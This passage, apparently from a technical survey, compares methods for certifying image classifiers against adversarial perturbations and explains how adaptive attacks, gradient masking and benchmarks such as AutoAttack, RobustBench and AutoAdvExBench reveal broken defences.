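This allowed Hu and colleagues to train networks with up to two billion parameters on ImageNet. They trained separate networks for the two l2 radii below.

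| Network | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

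At radius 1, the largest LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8.2 points higher than LiResNet's, and its clean accuracy is more than twice as high. At a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), it is only half a point ahead of the BRONet trained with extra images generated by a diffusion model, although it has more than 20 times as many parameters. Certified accuracy still rises slowly with model size.

Clean accuracy on ImageNet remains far below the 88.6% that BEiT-large, an ordinary image classifier, reaches. The loss is much smaller on easier datasets such as CIFAR-10. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with generated images, reached 92.7% clean accuracy on that dataset. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

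Developers can also adjust the trade-off without changing the architecture. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which extends Lipschitz networks to labelling every pixel in an image, does this by changing the temperature of the training loss. The temperature controls how strongly the loss favours larger margins over correct labels on difficult examples.

### Training for randomized smoothing

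For randomized smoothing, training has to produce a base classifier that labels most noisy copies of an image correctly. Cohen and colleagues did this by adding fresh Gaussian noise to every training image, which lowered accuracy on clean images. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while their smoothed versions reached 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.

Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) add a penalty to noise training in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*. Their theory covers classifiers that vote over random changes to both the input and the weights, and it links the certified radius to how strongly each layer can amplify a change. The penalty reduces this amplification by making the neurons' outputs less correlated. They report better certified robustness with little extra training time.

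Salman and colleagues went further in 2019 by training the smoothed classifier on its own adversarial examples. The attack must find an input whose noisy copies are mostly misclassified, because fooling the base classifier once may not change the vote. A count of votes has no useful gradient, so the attack instead lowers the average probability that the base classifier assigns to the correct label, estimated from several noisy copies. Training then uses noisy copies of the adversarial input. This targets the quantity that determines the certificate, but each training step requires many more passes through the network.

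With a denoiser, an existing classifier can be certified without retraining. In 2020, Salman and colleagues trained a network to remove noise and placed it before an ordinary classifier. The smoothing theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form another base classifier. The denoiser's mistakes don't invalidate the certificate, but they usually reduce the certified radius.

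Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues removed the need to train a denoiser in 2022. They used a pretrained diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise and therefore already has a denoiser for many noise levels. *Beyond Classification* (2025) gives the steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ. If that step multiplies the image by √α, then α = 1/(1 + σ²). For σ = 1 on the diffusion model's pixel scale, α is 0.5, so the noisy image is multiplied by about 0.71.
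3. Denoise the scaled image and pass the result to the classifier.

The ImageNet classifier was BEiT-large, so gains over Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 reflect a stronger classifier as well as the denoiser. Certification also takes a lot of compute, because every noisy copy has to pass through both the denoiser and the classifier, which are large models.

The classifier was trained on real photographs, and denoised images look somewhat different. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses this mismatch. Denoising in several steps can restore more detail but adds new randomness. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), voting over five denoised versions of each noisy copy, instead of using just one, raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

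With two labels, if each denoised version of an image has an 80% chance of getting the correct label, a majority vote of five is correct 94% of the time. If these probabilities are known exactly, the certified radius rises from 0.84σ to 1.57σ. However, voting strengthens whichever label is already ahead for a given noisy copy, so it can also make an uncertain wrong answer more consistent.

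## Which method certifies most on the same task, and at what cost?

The method that certifies most depends on the task. Branch and bound leads for small l-infinity changes to small images, a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound leads for larger l-infinity changes on CIFAR-10, and randomized smoothing leads for l2 changes to full-sized photographs. Each cell in the table gives certified accuracy, followed by the same classifier's clean accuracy in brackets.

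| Task | Branch and bound after certified training | Lipschitz-bounded network | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guarantee* | *Deterministic* | *Deterministic* | *Up to 0.1% chance of error per image* |
| *Test images* | *Full set* | *Full set* | *500* |
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.1 | 98.5% (99.3%) | 98.1% (99.0%) | – |
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.3 | 94.0% (98.9%) | 93.4% (98.5%) | – |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 2/255 | 65.1% (79.2%) | 56.9% (67.7%) | – |
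| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 35.8% (53.7%) | 40.4% (54.8%) | – |
| TinyImageNet, l-infinity 1/255 | 30.7% (39.8%) | 18.2% (25.7%) | – |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, l-infinity 1/255 | 14.1% (28.6%) | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, l2 36/255 | – | 81.7% (92.7%) | – |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | – | At most 55.8% (92.7%) | – |
| TinyImageNet, l2 36/255 | – | 35.0% (45.5%) | – |
| ImageNet, l2 0.5 | – | At most 41.2% (57.0%) | 49% (67%) |
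| ImageNet, l2 1 | – | 22.4% (41.0%) | 37% (57%) |

A dash marks a combination without a directly comparable figure. The full test sets contain 10,000 images each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and 50,000 for ImageNet.

In the branch-and-bound column, the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results come from networks trained with AD-CERT, a method from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The TinyImageNet result comes from Kaulen and colleagues' retuned MTL-IBP network, and the ImageNet result is an average over six networks trained with CC-Dist, a method from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. In the Lipschitz column, the l-infinity results come from SortNet, whose outputs never change by more than the largest change to any one input, and the l2 results come from Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt networks.

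The "at most" entries come from results at smaller radii, because an image certified at one radius is also certified at every smaller one. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at an l2 radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), so the same network can certify at most 55.8% at 0.5.

The smoothing results are Cohen and colleagues' 2019 figures, so they understate what smoothing can do now. In 2025, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* reported record certified accuracies for l2 changes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even the 2019 classifiers certify more full-sized ImageNet photographs at radii 0.5 and 1 than the 2026 LipNeXt networks do.

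### Which differences are large enough to matter

Retraining the same network from a different random start changes its certified accuracy. Over three runs each on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.8%, MTL-IBP 35.1% and CC-Dist 34.7%, with standard deviations or margins of up to 0.9 points. The order of these ReLU methods is therefore uncertain, but SortNet's lead of more than four points is much larger than this variation.

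A comparison in one codebase can also mislead if it reproduces a competing method poorly. At 2/255, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by 5.4 points. But its own CC-Dist network certified 59.8%, while the six original networks averaged 64.4%, which would reduce AD-CERT's lead to less than a point. The paper acknowledges that more tuning of CC-Dist could narrow the gap.

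Sample size matters most for smoothing, because it is slow and researchers usually test it on few images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* certified 250 ImageNet images, and Cohen and colleagues certified 500. With 500 randomly chosen images, a certified accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about four points at 95% confidence. Smoothing leads on ImageNet by at least 8 points at radius 0.5 and 15 at radius 1, so sampling error is unlikely to explain these leads.

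Certified accuracy on a subset that is not random can be much further from the accuracy on the full test set. The CC-Dist networks certified 14.1% of the downscaled ImageNet test set on average, but one of them certified only 5.6% of the first 500 images. The first 500 TinyImageNet images were unusually easy, with certified accuracy of 32.6% compared with about 27.6% overall.

### Why the leader changes with the radius

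AD-CERT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about eight points higher than SortNet's at a radius of 2/255, but almost five points lower at 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger radius.

Smoothing can be applied to these two tasks by converting an l2 certificate into an l-infinity one. On CIFAR-10, an l2 radius of 0.43 covers an l-infinity change of 2/255, and a radius of 1.74 covers 8/255. The smoothing formula for two labels then gives the share of noisy copies that the base classifier must label correctly.

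| Noise σ | Correct copies needed for 2/255 | Correct copies needed for 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.9% | Out of reach with 100,000 samples |
| 0.5 | 80.8% | 99.97% |
| 1 | 66.8% | 95.9% |

At 2/255, the classifier can make some mistakes under moderate noise and still be certified. At 8/255, it needs either near-perfect accuracy under strong noise or 96% accuracy under noise whose standard deviation equals the full range from black to white. Because of this conversion, smoothing has a realistic chance of certifying the most at 2/255 but very little chance at 8/255, where deterministic methods can certify the l-infinity set directly.

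A smoothed classifier would have to certify more than 65.1% of the test images at an l2 radius of 0.43 to lead at 2/255. The same conversion applies to LipNeXt, which falls short because it certifies only 55.8% at 0.42. But with the help of extra training images, it correctly classifies 92.7% of unchanged images, compared with 79.2% for AD-CERT. A user who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer LipNeXt.

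In a survey first published in 2020, Li and colleagues rank bounds by how tight they are on an ordinary network. From loosest to tightest, these are general Lipschitz bounds, intervals, zonotopes, linear bounds such as CROWN's, linear programs, and relaxations that treat several neurons together. This order does not predict certified accuracy after training. IBP-based training does best among ReLU networks despite its loose bounds, and SortNet's simple Lipschitz certificate beats branch and bound at 8/255.

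Their list of the largest dataset each approach had reached is now out of date. It gives MNIST for SMT, CIFAR-10 for MIP and branch and bound, TinyImageNet for Lipschitz bounds, and ImageNet only for smoothing. Branch and bound has since reached downscaled ImageNet, and Lipschitz networks have reached full-size ImageNet.

### What a certificate costs

| | Branch and bound | Lipschitz-bounded network | Randomized smoothing |
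|---|---|---|---|
| Certifies | The network itself | The network itself | A smoothed replacement |
| Architecture | Mostly ReLU networks, in practice with certified training | Specially designed layers | Any classifier |
| Strongest norm | l-infinity | The norm its layers control | l2 |
| Certainty | Deterministic | Deterministic | Small, chosen chance of error |
| Time per certificate | Milliseconds to the time limit | One pass through the network | Usually 100,000 passes |
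| Each later prediction | One pass | One pass | Typically 100 to 10,000 passes |

Each method usually works best for the norms listed in the table, but is not strictly limited to them. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) improves branch and bound for l2 sets, where earlier relaxations were often very loose. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, its method certified more than three times as many images as β-CROWN or BICCOS.

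A Lipschitz certificate takes the least computation because the network's ordinary output already contains the margin. Most of the computation happens earlier, in training. Training the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes about 18 minutes per pass through the ImageNet training images on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs.

The running time of branch and bound varies much more. To certify the AD-CERT networks, the researchers skipped misclassified images and ran an attack on the rest. If the attack failed, they tried IBP, CROWN, α-CROWN and finally the full α,β-CROWN search, which was limited to 400 seconds per image. These are the times for full test sets on part of an Nvidia A100 GPU.

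| Task | Total time | Average per test image | Images left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 13 minutes | 0.08 s | 0.02% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 15 hours | 5.3 s | 0.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73 hours | 26 s | 3.31% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10 hours | 3.6 s | 0.85% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43 hours | 15 s | 2.95% |

The average combines very different times for easy and hard images. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the attack failed on 85 images that the verifier also failed to certify. If each of these ran to the 400-second limit, together they took 34,000 of the 35,800 total seconds, and the verifier settled all the other images in about half an hour. In that case, a much shorter limit would have lost few certificates.

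At 2/255, a better verifier could raise AD-CERT from 65.1% to at most 68.4%, by certifying all the undecided images. Any larger improvement would require a different network.

Smoothing takes about the same time for every image if the number of samples is fixed. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 samples each would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. The estimate uses Cohen and colleagues' figure of about 110 seconds per image on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. A newer GPU would reduce the time, and a denoiser would increase it.

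At the same speed, a prediction from 1,000 noisy copies takes about 1.1 seconds, and one from 100 copies takes about 0.11 seconds. The smoothed classifier takes this long for every input, even when the user doesn't need a certificate. With branch and bound or a Lipschitz bound, the network predicts in a single pass, and the user can choose which inputs to certify.

### Can smoothing avoid the repeated sampling?

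Some methods stop sampling once the estimated radius is stable, or use fewer samples for easy images. Park and colleagues train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the result of the vote from the clean image. They run the vote on the training images and use the counts as training targets. Then they compare the surrogate's predictions with sampled lower bounds on a separate calibration set, and choose a correction δ large enough to cover most of its overestimates. For a new image, the surrogate predicts a top probability q, and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

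Suppose a surrogate for the small example network predicts 0.87 at the origin with σ = 1, and the correction is 0.03. The certified radius is then Φ⁻¹(0.84), or 0.99, compared with 1.11 from the exact vote. In Park and colleagues' image experiments, the method's certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling. It replaced up to 10,000 passes per image with one, and after about 100,000 queries it had saved as much computation as was needed to prepare the training targets.

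But the guarantee is weaker than the one from fresh sampling. It holds with high probability for an image drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images, and an attacker's image is not drawn that way. The certificate for a clean image applies to the smoothed classifier, which will keep its answer on every nearby image. But the deployed system returns the surrogate's answer, and an attacker might find a nearby image where the two disagree. Running the actual vote on each incoming image would remove this weakness, but it would require the computation that the surrogate was meant to avoid.

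### A controller, a small image network and an ImageNet classifier

Exact verification is the natural choice for a controller with five inputs, such as an ACAS Xu aircraft network. The leading tools settle the competition's queries about these networks in under two minutes and can prove properties of whole regions of inputs. Smoothing would replace the tested controller with a vote over its outputs on noisy sensor readings. A Lipschitz-bounded controller is feasible too, but would require retraining for a problem a verifier can already solve. Some verifiers can also check the controller together with the system it steers. CORA, for example, can follow a controlled car over time to check that it keeps a safe distance, according to its developers' description in Kaulen and colleagues' 2025 competition report.

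For a small image network such as those used on CIFAR-10, the best method depends on the threat and on whether the developer can retrain. With retraining, certified training followed by branch and bound works best for l-infinity changes of 2/255, SortNet for 8/255, and LipNeXt for l2 changes when every prediction has to be fast. Without retraining, exact verification usually fails. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* tested adversarially trained networks on 500 images each and certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, none on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 17.4% on TinyImageNet at 1/255. Because the rate varies this much, it is worth running the verifier before ruling it out. If it fails, randomized smoothing can still certify a smoothed version of the existing network, preferably with a denoiser in front.

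Branch and bound is not yet practical for a full-sized ImageNet classifier. It certifies 14.1% of images at 64 by 64 pixels, and only for a change of one brightness level per pixel. Smoothing is the best choice when the developer can run many passes per prediction and either wants to keep an existing classifier or needs the highest certified accuracy. LipNeXt suits a system that must answer in a single pass or without sampling error. At an l2 radius of 1, its certified accuracy is about 15 points lower than in the 2019 smoothing results and its clean accuracy about 16 points lower, and the gaps are probably larger compared with recent smoothing results.

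## Why do most defences have no useful certificate?

A defence is any change to a classifier intended to make it harder to attack. Researchers have published hundreds, and few come with a proof. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under attack, listed 98 defended classifiers for CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255 in April 2026. Only one entry included a certified accuracy.

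*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes three common kinds of defence. Some train the network to classify adversarial examples correctly, as adversarial training does. Others add a second classifier that detects and rejects adversarial examples, and others "purify" the input to remove the attacker's change before classification. All three are hard for a verifier to handle.

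### What stands in the way of a proof

Adversarial training works best on very large networks. The leaderboard's top entry is a WideResNet-94-16, a 94-layer network with layers 16 times as wide as in the original design. Its layer sizes imply about 14 million activations per CIFAR-10 image, roughly 130 times as many as in the largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified. In their PGD-trained MNIST network, 11% of the ReLUs were unstable. If the same share were unstable in the WideResNet, a verifier would have to handle about 1.5 million unstable ReLUs.

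Even small adversarially trained networks are hard to certify, because adversarial training lowers the loss only at the points the attack finds and does not keep a verifier's bounds tight. For instance, Mao and colleagues' verifier certified none of the ten images tested on a seven-layer PGD-trained network.

When a defence includes a detector, a counterexample must both change the label and get past the detector, so the verifier has to encode both conditions. Suppose the example network gets a detector that rejects any input with x1 above 1.2. The detector rejects the old adversarial example (1.25, 0), but (1.2, 1.3) gets past it and has a margin of zero, because the first ReLU outputs 2.5 and the second outputs zero. The detector has raised the radius only from 1.25 to 1.3. This detector adds a single inequality to the query, whereas a neural-network detector adds all of its own ReLUs.

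Input transformations often contain steps that verifiers handle badly. If a defence rounds both coordinates to the nearest 0.1 before passing them to the example network, an exact encoding needs an integer variable for each coordinate. A CIFAR-10 image would need 3,072 such variables. A looser proof is possible because rounding moves each coordinate by at most 0.05, so a certificate for the original network at ε + 0.05 also covers the defended network at ε. This certifies the origin up to 1.20, compared with an exact certificate of 1.25 without the defence. A purifier built from a diffusion model is much harder to verify, because it may run a large network many times in sequence and the verifier would have to encode every run.

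Random components raise a different problem. The same input can produce different labels, so a certificate has to bound the probability of the right label for every allowed change to the input. If a randomized classifier is right 90% of the time on the worst allowed input, an attacker who can keep trying succeeds after ten attempts on average. Randomized smoothing avoids this by certifying the outcome of a vote, but it replaces the original classifier, needs many passes per prediction and is unlikely to certify many CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

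Developers could instead use certified training, but at 8/255 it lowered clean accuracy by 37 percentage points on Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, though papers seldom report by how much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons use a similar architecture because nobody had published an ordinary result for the exact one. Even so, a developer choosing between losing about 8 points and losing 37 will usually choose adversarial training and go without a proof of robustness.

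### Not robust, or only unproven

A defence without a certificate may have adversarial examples near almost every input, or it may be robust but nobody can prove it. The table shows the difference for three RobustBench entries, dividing the CIFAR-10 test images by what is known about each at a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Network | Misclassified without any attack | Adversarial example found | Unknown | Certified |
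|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks (2020) | 6.21% | 93.53% | 0.26% | – |
| Five-layer network with certified training (2020) | 55.27% | 12.09% | 0.40% | 32.24% |
| Current leader, WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 6.32% | 19.97% | 73.71% | – |

The first network is not robust, which can be shown without a verifier. For the second, attacks and proofs together determine whether the network is robust on all but about 40 of the 10,000 images. The leader classifies 73.71% of images correctly under attack, more than twice the second network's share. It may well be robust on most of those images, but any of them could have an adversarial example that no attack has found, so this is weaker evidence of robustness than a proof.

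### Attacks as tests

When no proof is available, researchers attack the defence and report the accuracy that remains. The standard attack is PGD, which usually starts at a random point in the perturbation set and moves every coordinate by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss. If a coordinate leaves the set, the attack moves it back to the edge. It then repeats the step, often dozens of times.

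On the example network at ε = 1.3, the attack's result depends on its starting point. From (0.2, 0.1), where both ReLUs are active, the gradient points along x1 and the attack reaches (1.3, 0.1), where the margin is −0.1. If only one ReLU is active at the start, the attack ends at a corner, (1.3, 1.3) or (1.3, −1.3), also with a margin of −0.1. If both are inactive, as at (−0.5, 0.1), the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. Both are inactive in a quarter of the square, so a single run misses the adversarial example one time in four. Ten runs from independent starting points all miss it about once in a million tries.

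An image counts as surviving only if every run of the attack fails on it, so extra runs can lower the reported accuracy but never raise it. The same holds for adding different attacks. If one attack breaks images 1, 2 and 3 out of ten and another breaks images 3 and 4, their separate results are 70% and 80%, but the defence's accuracy under both attacks is 60%. A stronger attack can therefore lower the upper bound on robust accuracy, and a failed attack leaves it unchanged.

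PGD also requires choices, such as the step size and the loss, and a poor choice can make it fail. Multiplying the example network's margin by 100 changes no labels, so the robust radius is still 1.25. But the margin at (0.2, 0.1) becomes 210, and the slope of the cross-entropy loss there is about 10^−91. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 10^−45, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD does not move the input.

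AutoAttack removes most of these choices. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combine four attacks with fixed settings and count an image as surviving only if all four fail:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR uses a loss that divides the margin by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by 100 has no effect on it.
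- FAB looks for the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary.
- Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It doesn't use gradients at all.

Croce and Hein found that some of the four attacks failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well. They ran all four attacks on more than 50 published models, and in all but one case the accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had claimed, often by more than ten percentage points.

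Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues use AutoAttack to rank defences in *RobustBench*. They exclude defences that have mostly zero gradients, use randomness or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because these often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier more robust. They make an exception for defences with provable guarantees. They also welcome results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and a separate column lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved.

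### How a weak attack looks like robustness

The defence that rounds inputs to the nearest 0.1 shows why those restrictions are needed. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and PGD cannot move from any starting point. At ε = 1.3 the attack fails every time, although (1.3, 0) still gets label B. The robust radius is 1.25, the same as without the defence. This effect is called gradient masking, because the defence hides the direction the attack should follow without removing the adversarial examples.

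Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three types of obfuscated gradients and developed attacks for each. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines the types as shattered, stochastic, and exploding or vanishing gradients.

| Gradients | Typical cause | How an attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step with no useful slope, such as rounding | Keep the step when computing the output, but replace it with a smooth function when computing the gradient |
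| Stochastic | Random changes to the input or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Exploding or vanishing | A network that processes its own output many times | Rewrite the computation so that the gradient need not pass through every repetition |

Attackers can get around shattered gradients with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Against the rounding defence, the attacker computes the gradient as if rounding left the input unchanged. Starting from (0.2, 0.1), the attack reaches x1 = 1.3 and succeeds. A defence can also easily make gradients vanish by accident. If each of 50 repetitions halves the gradient, only about 10^−15 of it remains, and floating-point errors can swamp it.

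Gradient masking leaves traces. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the network beats one with full access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- An attack with no limit on ε still fails on some images.
- Raising ε does not help the attack.

PGD on the rounding defence shows the last two signs, since it fails at ε = 100 as it does at 1.3. Researchers then began to treat the list as a complete test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, particularly for defences that inject noise into the network. The signs do not cover every case of masking, so a stronger attack can still break a defence that shows none of them.

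### The record of broken defences

Detectors were among the first defences to fail. Their developers typically tested them only on adversarial examples made for the classifier alone. In the earlier example, the detector rejects x1 above 1.2, and every successful PGD run at ε = 1.3 ends at x1 = 1.3, so the detector catches them all and seems perfect. An attacker who knows about the detector looks instead for (1.2, 1.3), which it accepts. An attack designed for a particular defence is called adaptive. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) used adaptive attacks to defeat several detectors and input transformations with small changes to the input, and found that combining weak defences made them little stronger.

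Athalye and colleagues then examined all nine defences at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network and had no certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Because the sample covered the whole conference rather than only suspicious cases, this is probably the best estimate of how often such claims failed at the time. One of the two defences without obfuscated gradients was Madry and colleagues' adversarial training. RobustBench still lists their CIFAR-10 network, with 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack.

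By 2020, most papers proposing a defence included an adaptive attack on it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, all from papers that had attempted such an evaluation. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different kinds of defence, so they don't give a failure rate. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

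Recent leaderboard entries show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Several add a component to a network that someone else trained adversarially. The table compares each of these with the unmodified network, using RobustBench figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255.

| Added component | Original network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
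| MeanSparse on a WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE on a WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on a WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

AutoAttack showed an improvement in all four cases, but a different attack pushed the result below that of the original network. MeanSparse suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their average. This probably also flattened the gradient, since the attack that worked was APGD with BPDA. For the neural ODE, which replaces part of the network with a differential equation, adding adversarial examples computed on the original network to the evaluation was enough.

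Plain adversarially trained networks have held up much better. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard lists some of them with lower accuracy than AutoAttack found, but the difference is at most 0.13 points. Those lower figures come from the networks' original evaluations, which combined AutoAttack with another attack, MultiTargeted. On CIFAR-100, a later attack, MALT, lowered the leading network's accuracy by only 0.01 points. k-Winners-Take-All held up far worse. It keeps only the largest values in each layer, so a tiny change of input can alter which values are kept and make the gradient useless. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced it further to 7.40%. RobustBench also cites an adaptive evaluation of a different network with the same defence, which found 0.16% accuracy.

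### Automating the attacker

If adaptive attacks could be automated, every new defence could be tested with one before publication. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how close language models are to automating them. Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the code of 75 defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples for 1,000 images per defence. An agent breaks a defence if it cuts accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on the unmodified images. Twenty-four of the defences are clean rewrites from a self-study course, and the other 51 are the original research code for 46 papers.

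In the conference version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. The preprint reports how far an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got in attacking the 51 real defences. It got 31 of them to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. It therefore failed on most of the defences before it could attack them, and on some of the others because the gradients it obtained did not give a useful direction for the attack.

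These figures come from 2025 models and probably understate what newer ones can do. A score of 100% may be impossible for any attacker, because some defences keep more than half of their accuracy. The leaderboard's top network, for example, has 73.71% accuracy against every known attack, down from 93.68% without an attack. Carlini and colleagues add that a success on the benchmark does not conclusively break a defence, since they may have run some defences with poor settings.

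Their search for defences also shows a practical reason why outside researchers rarely certify someone else's defence. They could run the code from only 46 of the 211 suitable papers that had made it public. The usual obstacles were outdated software libraries and missing instructions.

### How large is the gap on CIFAR-10?

At 8/255, the most accurate network under the strongest known attacks classifies 73.71% of the test images correctly. The best certified accuracy in the previous section's comparison is SortNet's 40.4%, about 33 percentage points lower. SortNet classifies only 54.8% of unchanged images correctly, so it is less accurate without an attack than the first network is under attack.

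The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy has grown since 2018. That year, Madry and colleagues' network had 44.04% accuracy under attack, by today's measurement, and Gowal and colleagues had certified about 32%. Accuracy under attack has since risen by 30 points and certified accuracy by 8. Neither is rising quickly now. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe progress as slow even on small perturbations, partly because so many evaluations lack rigour.

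The 33-point gap could come partly from proofs that are too weak, partly from attacks that nobody has found yet, and partly from comparing two different networks. Running a verifier and an attack on the same network helps separate these causes.

| Network, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, certified training (RobustBench) | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
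| AD-CERT | 53.7% | About 36.7% | 35.8% |
| Seven layers, PGD training (Mao and colleagues) | 78.71% | 35.93% | Roughly zero, from ten images |

For the networks with certified training, verified accuracy is nearly as high as accuracy under attack. A perfect verifier would raise either network's verified accuracy by less than a point, so weak proofs explain almost none of their distance from the leader. For the PGD-trained network, the gap between the two measures is 36 points, and it is unknown how much of it a perfect verifier would close.

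The last two rows also suggest that requiring a certificate reduces robustness only slightly on small networks at this radius. PGD training leaves 35.93% accuracy under attack, and AD-CERT proves 35.8%. However, requiring the certificate lowers clean accuracy by about 25 points.

The leader's advantage therefore comes mostly from size and data. In one 2021 paper on RobustBench, three networks were trained with the same 100 million synthetic images, and accuracy under attack rose with network size, from 58.50% for a PreActResNet-18 to 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16. The current leader is larger still and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. Certified training has not benefited from size in the same way. When Kaulen widened his certified CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy rose but certified accuracy fell.

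The small corrections to other plain adversarially trained networks suggest that a better attack would not remove much of the 73.71%. But they show only that the known attacks agree with one another, and those attacks could all miss the same adversarial examples. On MNIST, exact verification showed that PGD had overstated robust accuracy by 0.3 points at the smallest radius tested and by almost 10 at the largest. An error of 10 points here would still leave a gap of more than 20, so undiscovered attacks are unlikely to account for most of the gap. Ruling out a larger error would require a verifier that works on the leading network itself.

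### The gap on ImageNet

Bunzel reports that the top ImageNet entry at an l-infinity radius of 4/255 is a Swin-L, a large vision transformer, with MeanSparse added. Its accuracy is 78.80% on clean images and 62.12% under AutoAttack. None of the certified results in the previous section covers 4/255 on full-sized photographs. The closest ones use smaller radii or smaller images, and the smoothing entries are converted from Cohen and colleagues' l2 radii of 1.5 and 3.

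| Result | l-infinity radius | Clean | Under attack or certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L with MeanSparse, under AutoAttack | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| Smoothing, certified | About 1/255 | 57% | 29% |
| Smoothing, certified | About 2/255 | 44% | 12% |
| Branch and bound at 64 by 64 pixels, certified | 1/255 | 28.6% | 14.1% |

Covering an l∞ perturbation of 4/255 by smoothing would take an l2 radius of 6.1. With σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, Cohen and colleagues' procedure can return a radius of at most 3.81, so it would certify no images at that size.

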